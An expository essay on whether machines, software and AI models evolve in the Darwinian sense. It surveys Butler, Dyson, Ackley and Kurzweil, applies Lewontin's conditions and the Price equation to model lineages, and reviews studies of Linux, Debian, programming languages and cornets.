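# Do machines evolve? Selection in software and hardware, and what it implies for the pace of AI

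## The claim that machines evolve, and the background it needs

Machine evolution is the idea that tools, machines and computer programs change from one generation to the next by a process like the one that changes living species. The English writer Samuel Butler proposed it in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and scientists and novelists have returned to it many times since. Since the 1990s, forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have also used it as a premise. They compare the half century or more of computing with the billions of years that life needed to produce a human brain, and conclude that machines are evolving very fast and will continue to.

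Set out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Computers have changed cumulatively over several decades, each generation building on the one before.
2. They did so by inheritance with modification and selective retention: engineers copied most of an earlier design, altered part of it, and kept some of the results while dropping others.
3. The fact that humans directed all this does not stop it from being evolution.
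4. Evolution is therefore a guide to how fast AI will improve.

Someone can accept part of this and reject the rest. A historian of computing might agree that machines change cumulatively but attribute most of the change to engineers' calculations and little of it to selection. A biologist might agree that machines evolve in the full sense of the word but still think this doesn't help predict the pace of AI, because living things evolve at very different speeds. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same shape for hundreds of millions of years, while influenza viruses change enough in a year or two to make a vaccine out of date.

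### Natural selection, artificial selection and lineages

Darwin's theory explains how species come to fit their surroundings without anyone planning it. *Evolution by natural selection* is change in a population because its members vary, offspring inherit the variation, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Suppose some beetles on a green bush are green and others brown, and young beetles inherit their parents' colour. If birds find and eat the brown ones more often, green beetles leave more young, and after enough generations most beetles on the bush are green, though no single beetle has changed colour. The biologist Richard Lewontin later stated the theory as a few conditions that don't mention genes, so we can ask whether a population of programs or chips meets them.

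Darwin began the *Origin* with pigeons and farm animals. A pigeon fancier who wants birds with larger tails lets only the largest-tailed birds mate, and repeats this for years. This is *artificial selection*, in which a breeder or other agent decides which variants reproduce. Biologists count the result as evolution even though the breeder has a goal, so breeding is the obvious comparison for the claim that machines evolve under human direction. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a breeder has to wait for a large-tailed chick to hatch, whereas an engineer can draw the part they want.

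A *lineage* is a line of ancestors and descendants. Dogs and the wolves they came from belong to one lineage. If the word applies to software at all, the successive versions of an operating system also belong to one lineage, because each release keeps most of the code from the previous one.

### How far computing has come, and how people make AI models

An Intel chip from 1971 had 2,300 transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), and the company's latest products thirty years later had more than 10 million, according to The Economist's article *2001* (2001). That is about twelve doublings. *The future of computing*, in Science News, says an ordinary computer now has billions of tiny computing elements. But these figures count parts, and more parts need not mean more design. The Economist article said the basic wiring patterns had stayed the same while engineers shrank them.

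Most AI models today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called *parameters*. *Training* sets these numbers. For a language model, the training software starts with random values, feeds in a stretch of text, and compares the model's prediction of the next word or piece of a word with the one that follows. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. In its standard form, this loop gradually improves one set of numbers, with no population of rivals and no reproduction. So if AI models evolve, it is mostly through what happens between one model and the next.

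A finished model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and almost for free. They can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as medical questions with good answers. The new model starts with all its parent's parameters and usually ends up close to them, so a base model and its fine-tuned versions form a lineage in a fairly literal sense. A company's successive flagship models can be more loosely related. If the company trains the new one from fresh random values, it passes down code, data and its staff's know-how rather than parameters.

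Developers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring, such as mathematics problems with known answers or bugs to fix in real programs. Scores influence which version a company releases and which model its customers choose. A benchmark can therefore affect which models people keep copying and building on, much as a breeder's standards affect which pigeons have chicks.

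The usual measure of the work that goes into training is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers that the computer stores in its own form of scientific notation. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training a language model at about six FLOP for each parameter and each piece of text. Two of the six go into making the guess (a multiplication and an addition), and four into working out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of training text would then need

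6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The figure is an amount of work, like the litres of fuel used on a journey, not a speed. It does not measure ability either, because better methods achieve more with the same number of operations.

### From Butler's letter to the computer age

Butler had gone to New Zealand as a young man and read Darwin there. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", began with his generation's pride in the improvements "daily taking place in all sorts of mechanical appliances" and went back to the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley as the earliest forms of "mechanical life". Taylor and Dorin's history of such ideas, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, recounts that Butler observed that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants, asked where this would end, and answered that humans were creating their own successors. He supposed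 that for a long time the machines would still need people to feed and repair them and to produce their offspring, and would therefore treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs.

In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler answered the objection that machines do not reproduce by comparing them to flowers that need a bee to carry their pollen. A plant reproduces even though another species does part of the work, and a machine may likewise reproduce through other machines and the people who run them. On this view, the labour humans spend on "making machines breed better and better", in Butler's phrase, is part of how machines reproduce.

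Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, imagined something closer to Darwin's beetles. In a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, he described a machine with a brain of wheels and connecting bands. Whenever two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. Marshall then supposed that the machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, and natural selection would be in full operation. Humans choose nothing once the first machine exists. The paper was not published until 1994, so it can have had little influence on the writers who followed.

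Fiction carried the idea into the twentieth century. Perhaps its neatest statement is in Laurence Manning's 1933 magazine story *The Call of the Mech-Men*. As Taylor and Dorin retell it, two explorers find robots from another world living in caverns under the Earth. The robots are amused to hear that humans think themselves the masters of their machines. They see people feeding the machines, tending them and building improved ones every year: "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!"

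The historian George Dyson (1997), who borrowed Butler's title for *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, applied the idea to software. IBM shipped its model 650 computer with 6,000 lines of code in 1954. The first release of OS/360, an operating system for its later mainframes, had just under 400,000 instructions in 1966, and the system had grown to 2 million by the early 1970s. Dyson described a kind of mutual selection in which programming systems prospered if many machines could run them, and machines tied to dead languages or failing operating systems went extinct. *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?*, Salon's review of the book, summarized the mechanism as what works survives, and what doesn't gets deleted, "either by us or on its own". Deletion "by us" is artificial selection and deletion "on its own" is natural selection, and the dispute over human direction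 is about the difference between them.

Dyson raised that dispute directly, asking whether the analogy is deeply flawed because people design, engineer and copy software. The reply was that software corresponds to a molecule of DNA, not to an organism. DNA also needs a living cell's machinery to be copied, so a program's dependence on a host makes it more lifelike. This is a good answer to the complaint that programs cannot reproduce on their own, but a much weaker answer to the complaint about design. Programmers write new code in the hope that it will work better, whereas a cell copying DNA does not compose new stretches of it with that aim.

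Some programs do evolve without a programmer writing each one, and Dyson wrote at length about the first of them. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Barricelli filled 512 memory cells of an early computer at Princeton with numbers chosen by drawing playing cards, and set rules by which the numbers copied themselves, moved and changed when they collided. Groups of numbers that helped one another to reproduce soon appeared, and so did parasites. But within a few hundred generations a single variety would take over the memory, and evolution stopped until Barricelli varied the rules from one region to another. Later versions played a simple board game. In 1963 they briefly played as well as a human beginner but then improved no further, which Barricelli blamed on tight limits on instructions and machine time.

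The computer scientist Ackley (2000) makes the modern argument most fully in *Real artificial life*. Ackley wrote that programs had grown from a few bytes to hundreds of megabytes over sixty years. Ackley treated source code, the text that programmers write, as the genome, and the running program as the body that develops from it. A line-by-line comparison of Ackley's own research program with GIMP, an otherwise unrelated image editor, gave direct evidence of inheritance. The two programs shared identical passages because the makers of both had included the same free package for matching patterns in text. GIMP contained two copies of it, as genomes often contain duplicate genes. Such matches prove common descent, but they don't show whether the package spread by winning some competition or because a few programmers judged, correctly, that it would save them work.

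Ackley argued that human direction need not change the nature of the process "in the least", because in a large enough market "nobody is in charge". Ackley's example was the IBM personal computer of 1981. Its designers left out the passwords and protected memory of older shared machines, since only one person would use it and there were essentially no viruses at the time. Viruses began spreading by floppy disk almost at once, and the industry spent the following decades patching. No engineer intended that outcome, and to Ackley it looked like blind, reactive evolution. The case does show that an industry can end up where none of its members meant to go. But someone deliberately designed each step, so "blind" fits the market better than it fits the engineers.

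Ackley was more careful about the future. He wrote that computing might be at the edge of its own Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago, but that no one could be certain how quickly things would go, and that the comparison was between three billion years of natural evolution and perhaps a century of artificial evolution. The Economist repeated much of this a year later. It judged machines to be "clearly evolving", and contrasted life's billions of years with the "giant strides" of computers in half a century. The same article called AI research famous for its failures, so its author evidently did not think rapid evolution had to bring intelligence soon.

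In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2001) stated the last step of the argument as a law, without the earlier caution. Kurzweil called exponential growth "a feature of any evolutionary process", including technology. As evidence, the essay counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance since the Second World War, a factor of over four billion, and it extended the trend far into the twenty-first century. That record covers only computers, and Barricelli's numbers are enough to refute the claim about "any" evolutionary process, because they varied, inherited and competed but then stopped changing.

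### The case for saying that machines do not evolve

In *The Accelerating Evolution of Machines*, the writer and software engineer Scaruffi (2018) rejects the claim that machines evolve. Scaruffi says of the modern computer that "WE evolved it", and argues that no machine had yet created a better machine. If humanity died out tomorrow, Scaruffi adds, its watches, coffee makers and computers would die out too. Scaruffi would say that machines evolve only if they survived and built other machines without human help, and found none that did.

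A definition of "evolve" that excludes computers because they need humans to reproduce is too strict. The domestic silk moth can barely fly and would probably die out soon without people to breed it. Yet it descends from a wild moth through thousands of years of breeding, and no biologist would deny that it has evolved.

Scaruffi's better point is against comparisons of speed, such as the common claim that a machine learned to recognise a cat in a few years while evolution took many millions. The engineers who built the machine had brains that were products of those same millions of years, and they put what they knew into it. Counting only from the 1940s, when computers began, therefore leaves out most of the time the process took. This objection holds even if machines evolve in every sense a biologist would require.

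## What a process needs to count as evolution

Needing human help, then, does not rule evolution out. For what would rule it in, biologists and philosophers most often cite three conditions from Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*:

1. Variation: different individuals in a population have different forms, physiologies and behaviours.
2. Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
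3. Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations, so that fitness itself is heritable.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin did not specify how offspring come to resemble their parents, and wrote that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance. The conditions also don't include competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more food than they can use and one divides faster, its share keeps rising, so the population still evolves. Software's lack of genes therefore does not rule out machine evolution, and neither does the fact that a new copy of a program takes nothing away from the others.

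The condition on heredity is slightly too strong. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives the example of a population in which tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects fitness. Lewontin's later version (1980) required only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and is better suited to machines.

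Chip designs meet all three conditions fairly easily. At any time several companies sell processors that differ in speed, price and power use. Some designs have many successors and others none. Intel introduced its Itanium processors for large servers in 2001 and stopped shipping them in 2021 without a replacement, but it still adds new chips to its x86 line, which dates from 1978. A new x86 chip also resembles its predecessors much more than it resembles a rival's chip, since it has to run the programs written for them.

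The resemblance is easier to check in operating systems, because related versions share lines of code. The makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, started from an older version called Debian, and the makers of Linux Mint started from Ubuntu. Many other versions of Linux have no descendants.

An AI model whose developer publishes its parameters also meets the requirements. Some base models have thousands of fine-tuned descendants, which inherit their parameters, and others have hardly any. The case is weaker for a flagship model that a company trains from fresh random values, because any resemblance to its predecessor then comes from the company rather than from the predecessor itself.

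Godfrey-Smith's definition adds to Lewontin's the requirement that the variation *cause* the differences in reproduction. Without this requirement, luck and hitchhiking would count as selection. For example, the photograph of a green hill that Microsoft chose as the background for Windows XP reached hundreds of millions of computers because people wanted the operating system. Its spread doesn't show that it was fitter than other photographs.

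### Which thing reproduces

In all these cases, the members of the population were designs. Treating physical copies or whole product lines as the members instead can change whether a process counts as evolution.

If a factory makes a million identical phones, they fail the test as a population of individual phones, because they do not differ and no phone is another's parent. Small differences would not make them pass, because the factory builds every phone from the same design files and not from an earlier phone. If one phone has an unusually durable battery, no later phone inherits it. Over the years the weaker phones will break, and the average phone still in use will be sturdier than the average phone sold. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of change culling and does not count it as evolution by natural selection, because nothing has reproduced. It is still selection in a wider sense. According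 to Lewens in *Cultural Selection*, the theorist George Price wanted a general account of selection that would include a shopper keeping some apples from a pile and rejecting others.

If the individual is the design, those million phones are a measure of one design's success against its rivals. Biologists who write about units of selection call something that produces copies of itself a *replicator*. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an *interactor* as something that meets its environment as a whole in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. The design would be the replicator, and the phones that people buy, drop and recommend would be interactors. But the number of copies made of a design is a poor guide to how many later designs will descend from it. Xerox built only about 2,000 of its Alto computers in the 1970s,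 yet nearly every desktop computer since has had something like the Alto's windows and mouse pointer.

A product line is a worse candidate, because releasing this year's phone makes the line longer, which is more like growth than reproduction. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discusses a similar puzzle about a herd of buffalo that grows and then splits. The herd arguably reproduces when it splits. The closest equivalent to such a split in software is a fork, in which some programmers copy a project's code and develop it separately.

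Godfrey-Smith defines reproduction as the production of a new individual of broadly the same kind, mainly through the causal role of particular individuals that already exist. The parent need not build anything, so the work of engineers and factories does not by itself rule out a design as a parent. A retrovirus such as HIV causes an infected cell to copy the viral genes into the cell's own DNA, and the cell later makes new virus particles from its own materials. Godfrey-Smith calls this *formal reproduction* because the parent determines the offspring's form but contributes no matter to it.

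The philosopher James Griesemer has defended a stricter definition, under which parents must contribute material parts to their offspring. Almost no machine would meet it. Godfrey-Smith rejects it because retroviruses, which clearly evolve, would fail it too. He does concede that formal reproduction depends on other things that reproduce in the ordinary way.

Lewontin described an experiment that is even more like a factory. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of raw materials and a copying enzyme. Occasional copying mistakes produced variants, some of which multiplied faster than the original. When the experimenters added a chemical that interfered with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took 1.0. People supplied the enzyme, the raw materials and the interfering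 chemical, but Lewontin still counted the result as natural selection.

Copying by someone else is acceptable, but it matters what they copy from. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Edward Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copied each boat from another boat, and nobody copied the very bad ones because they sank after a voyage or two. A single physical boat could be a parent, because its quirks could turn up in the next one. The same is true of AI models. If someone downloads a model, fine-tunes it and shares the resulting file, anyone who copies that file gets the changes. Lee treats the running program as the individual. This seems less apt, because a program normally starts from a stored file and not from another running program, so whatever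 happens to it while it runs is usually lost when it stops.

### Viruses that never mutate, and designs that come back

A computer virus copies itself, often without further involvement from its author. But in *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection, because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation. If one virus spreads to a million computers as exact copies, the population has grown without evolving, because there is no variation. If two viruses are in circulation and one spreads faster, the mixture does evolve, by the same reasoning as for Lewontin's bacteria. But the evolution ends once the faster virus has taken over, and it can start again only if a programmer releases a new one. Self-copying is therefore not enough to keep evolution going, and HIV and the boats show that it isn't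 necessary for evolution either.

Engineers can revive an old design from an archive. In the late 2000s, Intel based the processor cores of an experimental graphics chip called Larrabee on the original Pentium of 1993, which it had long since replaced in its main products. Larrabee's cores count as descendants of the Pentium because Lewontin's conditions set no limit on the time between parent and offspring, and a seed may also lie in the ground for decades before it grows. A design that sits unread in an archive, however, has survived but not yet reproduced. Fitness is hard to measure when old designs can be revived. A biologist can usually be sure that an extinct species will leave no more descendants, but a design with no successors today might acquire some in twenty years if somebody has kept the files.

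### More and less Darwinian populations

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, so very different populations qualify. In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith therefore treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, how much variation there is, how strongly members compete, and how far members' success depends on their own features rather than on circumstances. Another is the smoothness of the *fitness landscape*, which is high when a small change in a design makes only a small difference to its success. He did not claim that the list was complete.

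In the clearest biological cases, copying is very accurate but not perfect, and most changes are small. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate for animal and plant cells of at most about one mutation per ten billion DNA letters per generation. Machines have no single rate like this. A computer copies a file exactly, and then a programmer rewrites thousands of lines for the next version, which is a much larger change than most mutations.

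On smoothness, AI models are closer to living things than ordinary programs are. Altering one character in a program's source code will often stop it from working. A tiny change to one of a neural network's parameters usually makes almost no difference to its behaviour, and training depends on this. (A small improvement in behaviour may still mean a large gain in users, if it is enough to put a model ahead of its rivals.)

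Operating systems clearly compete, since most personal computers run one at a time, but they succeed less clearly through intrinsic merit. MS-DOS owed much of its dominance to IBM's decision to offer a version of it with its 1981 personal computer. AI models compete less directly, because a programmer can use several in an afternoon, although their developers compete for money and computing hardware.

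Horizontal transfer, in which a trait passes between lineages instead of from parent to offspring, is common in all three. Engineers read their competitors' papers, hire their staff and use the same free software. Boudry and Friederich argue that as developers share improvements across lineages, descent becomes tangled and natural selection "loses traction". But they also note that horizontal transfer is especially common among bacteria and similar microbes, and nobody doubts that bacteria evolve. Sharing means that a trait's survival no longer depends on the survival of the lineage it came from. A training technique can spread through the whole industry even if the company that invented it goes bankrupt, and then it makes more sense to ask how the technique evolved than how the company's models did.

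The fine-tuned descendants of a published model look most like a clear Darwinian population because they are numerous, they have identifiable parents, and many of the changes are small. Chip designs look least like one because there are few of them, each takes years, and engineers test most alternatives in simulation before any chip exists. Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important difference, but Godfrey-Smith's definition does not require variation to be random. Where variation is directed, selection still occurs but may explain less of the result.

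### How much of the change is selection

The *Price equation* splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), Price published the equation in 1970 and later called the two parts selective change and environmental change.

Suppose a population consists of several types. Type *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population and has a trait value *zᵢ*, such as a height or a test score. Its relative fitness *wᵢ* is its number of descendants per member, divided by the average for the whole population, so the average of *w* is 1. After one generation its share is *qᵢwᵢ*. Its descendants may also differ from it by some amount *Δzᵢ*. The old and new averages are then

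old average = Σ *qᵢzᵢ*

new average = Σ *qᵢwᵢ*(*zᵢ* + *Δzᵢ*)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. Subtracting one from the other gives

change = (Σ *qᵢwᵢzᵢ* − Σ *qᵢzᵢ*) + Σ *qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ*.

The part in brackets is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if types with high trait values tend to leave more descendants. The rest is the average difference between parents and offspring, in which fitter parents count for more. In the usual notation,

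*Δz̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E*w*(*Δz*).

The covariance is the *selection term* and the remainder is the *transmission term*. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, explains that, because of the weighting, a parent that reproduces little adds little to the average, however much its offspring differ from it. In AI, a brilliant redesign of a model therefore barely affects the average if hardly anyone goes on to use it.

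The next example has three imaginary families of AI models. The trait is a benchmark score, and a family's share is its share of all use. From one year to the next, users move towards the better models, and each company also replaces its model with a redesigned one that scores 12 points higher.

| Family | Score | Share of use | Relative fitness | New share | Successor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
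| A | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 62 |
| C | 60 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.45 | 72 |

The average score at the start is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 47. With the new shares but the old models, it would be 0.25 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.45 × 60 = 52, so selection adds 5 points. Redesign adds 12 to every successor and brings the average to 64. Selection therefore accounts for 5 of the 17 points gained, or about 29%.

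Someone who saw only the rise from 47 to 64 could not work this out. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle 2020) made the same point with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each newcomer learned from five earlier singers. In the first version, newcomers preferred teachers with simple, predictable songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but simplified what they learned. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity looked almost identical, although selection drove the trend in the first version, was absent in the second and opposed it in the third. Biologists can usually treat the transmission term as roughly zero for genes, because mutations are random with respect to what would be useful, but nobody can do so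 for products that engineers are trying to improve.

The 5 points also need careful interpretation. The covariance would be the same if people had switched to family C because it was cheap, but then, by Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement, there would have been no selection for high scores. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* (2021) notes that chance can also inflate a covariance. The calculation also assumes that we know which model descends from which. Lewens imagines an inventor whose mediocre gadget gets a lot of attention and leads many people to build something much better and quite unlike it. If those inventions are the gadget's descendants, the gadget was extremely fit, which seems absurd. If they are not, because they don't resemble it, then the count of descendants already depends on resemblance, and the equation needs the two kept separate. Fine-tuned models with a recorded parent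 mostly avoid this problem, but a new flagship model that borrows ideas from a dozen rivals does not.

Even the split between the two terms is partly a convention. Suppose the more popular families earned more and could afford bigger improvements, so that redesign added 4 points to A, 10 to B and 20 to C. The average would then rise by 18. Selection on the old scores would still contribute 5 points, and the average improvement, weighted by the original shares, would contribute 9. The remaining 4 arise only because the families that gained users were also the ones that improved most. Price's usual form counts them as transmission. An alternative form, which *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* (2022) uses, compares fitness with the *offspring's* trait and so counts them as selection. Godfrey-Smith sees no principled reason to prefer either form.

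### What selection can do without new designs

The same equation yields a famous result about fitness itself, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a simple version. If the trait *z* is fitness, and offspring are exactly like their parents, the transmission term disappears and

change in average fitness = Var(*f*) / average fitness,

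where Var(*f*) is the variance, a measure of how much fitness differs between members. A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. It stops rising when all the members are equally fit.

In the example, the variance in fitness is 0.4375. If no company redesigned anything and each family kept its original fitness, average fitness would rise from 1 to 1.4375 after the first year. The average score would rise from 47 to 52, then to about 56, and then slowly towards 60 as family C took over. It could never pass 60, because selection can only spread the best model that already exists. Any longer rise needs new variants, so for a forecaster the rate at which engineers (or AI systems) produce better designs matters at least as much as the strength of competition. Fisher's result can't be used to estimate that rate, since it assumes there are no new variants. The Price equation gives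 an exact account of a change that has already happened, but it doesn't predict next year's change.

### Why the answer depends on where one looks

The example treated each released family as an individual. In the Price equation, the analyst chooses what counts as an individual. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015) makes this explicit by treating whatever carries the label *i* as what selection acts on. Everything that happens inside an individual, including any selection there, goes into the transmission term.

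Suppose that each company achieved its 12-point improvement by making four drafts of the successor. One scored 8 points less than the old model, one 4 less, one the same, and one 12 more. The engineers released the best and deleted the others. The average draft was no better than the old model, so if drafts are the individuals, all 12 points came from selection. Now suppose instead that the engineers worked out what was wrong with the old model and gained 12 points with a single draft. Then there was no selection among drafts. In a case in between, the drafts score 4, 6, 10 and 12 points above the old model, so the average draft gains 8 and choosing the best adds 4. In all three cases, the equation for released families gives 5 points for selection and 12 for redesign.

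Moving up a level has the opposite effect. If the whole industry is a single lineage, there are no others to compare it with, so the covariance is zero and all 17 points count as transmission. The same history can therefore contain 0, 5 or 17 points of selection, depending on whether we count industries, families or drafts.

None of these answers is wrong, but they matter to the dispute over whether machines evolve or people design them. Nettle would keep the word "Darwinian" for cases in which selection has a prominent part in explaining good design. By that standard the three families are a doubtful case, but the work inside each company might be a very clear one if the engineers had little idea beforehand which draft would win. An outsider with data on scores and use could calculate the 5 points. But companies rarely publish the drafts they reject, so the outsider could not tell how much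 of the 12 came from insight and how much from trying things and keeping what worked.

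## What studies of software, hardware and AI model lineages have found

Companies keep most rejected drafts to themselves, but released products leave good records. Researchers have used methods from biology to study the histories of operating systems, programming languages, musical instruments and AI models. Most of this work shows that later designs descend from earlier ones or that designs change over time, but neither is evidence of selection. For example, scholars can trace a medieval manuscript's ancestry through the copying errors it shares with others, even though scribes didn't pass on those errors because readers preferred them. To show selection, a study would have to compare rival variants and find that some left more descendants because of a trait they had.

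### How operating systems grow

In 1969 the computer scientist Meir Lehman studied how IBM developed its software. That work led to eight "laws of software evolution", whose history Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) trace in *The evolution of the laws of software evolution*. One law is that users become less satisfied with a program unless programmers keep adapting it. Others are that a program in use keeps growing, and that it becomes more complex unless someone works to simplify it. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested the laws on 705 releases of nine open-source projects and could confirm only two, continuing change and continuing growth.

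Israeli and Feitelson (2010), in *The Linux kernel as a case study in software evolution*, examined 810 versions of the core of the Linux operating system, released over 14 years. They found more support for Lehman's laws about growth than for his other laws. Functions (sections of code that each do one job) became simpler on average, mainly because programmers had added many small ones. Lehman's laws describe how a single program changes over time and don't compare it with rivals, so they cannot show selection.

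Debian, the version of Linux from which Ubuntu descends, is more like a population. Its maintainers distribute thousands of separate packages, and for each release they drop some, keep others and add new ones. Fortuna, Bonachela and Levin (2011), in *Evolution of a modular software network*, followed the first ten major releases, in which the number of packages rose from 448 to 28,245, about six doublings in just under thirteen years. Many packages depend on others, which the user has to install first, and some pairs conflict, so a computer cannot have both installed. Dependencies rose from 539 to 101,521 and conflicts from 28 to 4,755.

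Fortuna and colleagues then simulated a user who installs packages in random order and skips any that conflict with those already installed. This user could install 95.7% of the packages in the first release but only 71.1% in the tenth, though the number installed rose from about 430 to about 20,000. The share of conflicts that fell within modules, which are groups of packages that depend mostly on one another, rose from 50% to 74%, so a conflict became less likely to block software in other modules. When the researchers scrambled the dependencies to break up the modules, the simulated user could install fewer packages in almost every release, and the loss was greatest in the last three.

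The modular structure is useful, but its usefulness doesn't show how it arose. Debian's maintainers might have designed it deliberately, or programmers might have produced it unintentionally by reusing code from packages they knew. Fortuna and colleagues compare dropped packages to extinct species, but they did not test whether some trait made a package more likely to survive. Comparing the packages that maintainers dropped with those they kept, using the same records, could test this. A later analysis, *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, confirmed that the modules are not just a side effect of how many links each package has, but it also leaves open whether modular packages did better than others.

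Popularity is also weak evidence of selection. The biophysicists Tin Yau Pang and Sergei Maslov counted how often each package appeared on more than 2 million Linux computers and each gene in about 500 species of bacteria. The same curve fitted both sets of counts, with most components rare and a few almost everywhere. In *Researchers find surprising similarities between genetic and computer codes* (2013), Maslov calls horizontal gene transfer "a kind of file sharing between bacteria". But a package can be on nearly every computer because many other packages depend on it, even if few users have heard of it.

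### Linux and a gut bacterium

In *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (2010), Koon-Kiu Yan and colleagues compared the Linux kernel's *call graph*, a map of which functions call which others, with a map of which genes switch other genes on or off in the bacterium *E. coli*. Both are hierarchies, but their shapes are very different. In *Linux Versus E. coli*, the science writer Zimmer (2010) calls the functions or genes at the bottom, which control nothing else, "workhorses". Over 95% of the bacterium's genes are workhorses. In Linux, more than 80% of the 12,391 functions were in the levels above and made heavy use of the same few workhorses. As a result, about four in five Linux modules overlapped with others, compared with one in twenty in *E. coli*.

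The bacterium's workhorse genes are its oldest and have changed little, whereas programmers have heavily rewritten the oldest functions in Linux. Yan and colleagues also found that the most highly connected parts changed fast in Linux and slowly in the bacterium. They reason that a random mutation in a part that many others rely on usually does harm, so natural selection removes it. A programmer who changes a widely used function can correct everything that calls it before releasing the new version.

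This is some evidence that people make different kinds of changes from those that survive in nature. It doesn't show how heavily programmers selected among proposed changes, because the call graph contains only the code they kept. It also compares only one operating system with one bacterium. Zimmer notes that the human genome, in which many genes control others, may be more top-heavy than that of *E. coli*. If so, a top-heavy network would not be a reliable sign of design.

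### Programming languages and bursts of change

Valverde and Solé (2015), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages*, tried to reconstruct a family tree of programming languages. These languages have no agreed genome, so they used Wikipedia's records of which language influenced which. They explain in *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages* that they measured the similarity of languages from this network, much as an online shop works out which products to recommend together. They recovered the main known families and found much borrowing between them. Python's compact notation for building lists, for example, came from Haskell, a language of a quite different type.

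New programming languages also tended to appear in bursts, when a new technology or kind of work created opportunities for them. Java, JavaScript and PHP all appeared in 1995, as the Web was becoming popular. The pattern resembles what palaeontologists call *punctuated equilibrium*, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. According to *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, a study of Asian looms and languages, such bursts are typical of technology, including looms and the sizes of ships. DNA sequences and basic vocabulary change more gradually, probably because most changes to them are random and have little effect.

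In *A cultural diffusion model for the rise and fall of programming languages* (2015), Valverde and Solé reproduced the statistics of languages' rise and fall with a simple model in which programmers take up languages that others already use, or decide not to use them. El·lipse's *Punctuated evolution*, an article on the work of Valverde's group, reports that in simulations such copying may also be enough to produce bursts. Bursts followed by long stability therefore don't necessarily show that the best designs won. Merit may still have mattered despite the model's good fit, since quite different processes can produce the same curve, as with Nettle's singers, but a language's popularity curve isn't enough to show why it won. The family tree may also be skewed, because Wikipedia's editors may be quicker to credit a famous language than an obscure one.

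### Cornets and processors

Niles Eldredge, one of the two palaeontologists who proposed punctuated equilibrium, also collects cornets, brass instruments like short trumpets. *Do Technical Artefacts Evolve?* (Barnet, 2006) describes how, in 2002, he analysed his collection of more than 500 instruments with the program he used to work out the family trees of trilobites, an extinct group of sea animals. The resulting tree was badly tangled. Useful features jumped from one branch to another, many models appeared at once, and old designs came back.

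The "English bell" spread from one branch of the cornet's family tree to another. In about 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the instrument, from the right of the valves to the left, which made the cornet easier to hold. British makers soon did the same. Other makers put the new bell on cheaper cornets with an older type of valve, a branch that had previously lacked it. A tree-building program that only allows branches to split would have to count this as a second invention. Eldredge and a colleague later drew the history of 39 cornets as a network, in which branches can join as well as split. Gray, Greenhill and Ross recommend using biologists' tree-building methods to study culture, but warn that both culture and biology are often far from tree-like.

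The cornets clearly show descent, and they also give some hints of selection. Courtois's design dominated for much of the second half of the nineteenth century and then almost disappeared in about 1900. Eldredge put this down to a public taste for modern-looking instruments and not to any fault in how the old ones played. If so, buyers did select, but for appearance. This is one expert's reading of the history, though, and not a count of how many instruments of each kind people bought and why. (Makers have since revived the old design, with its deep bend in the tube.)

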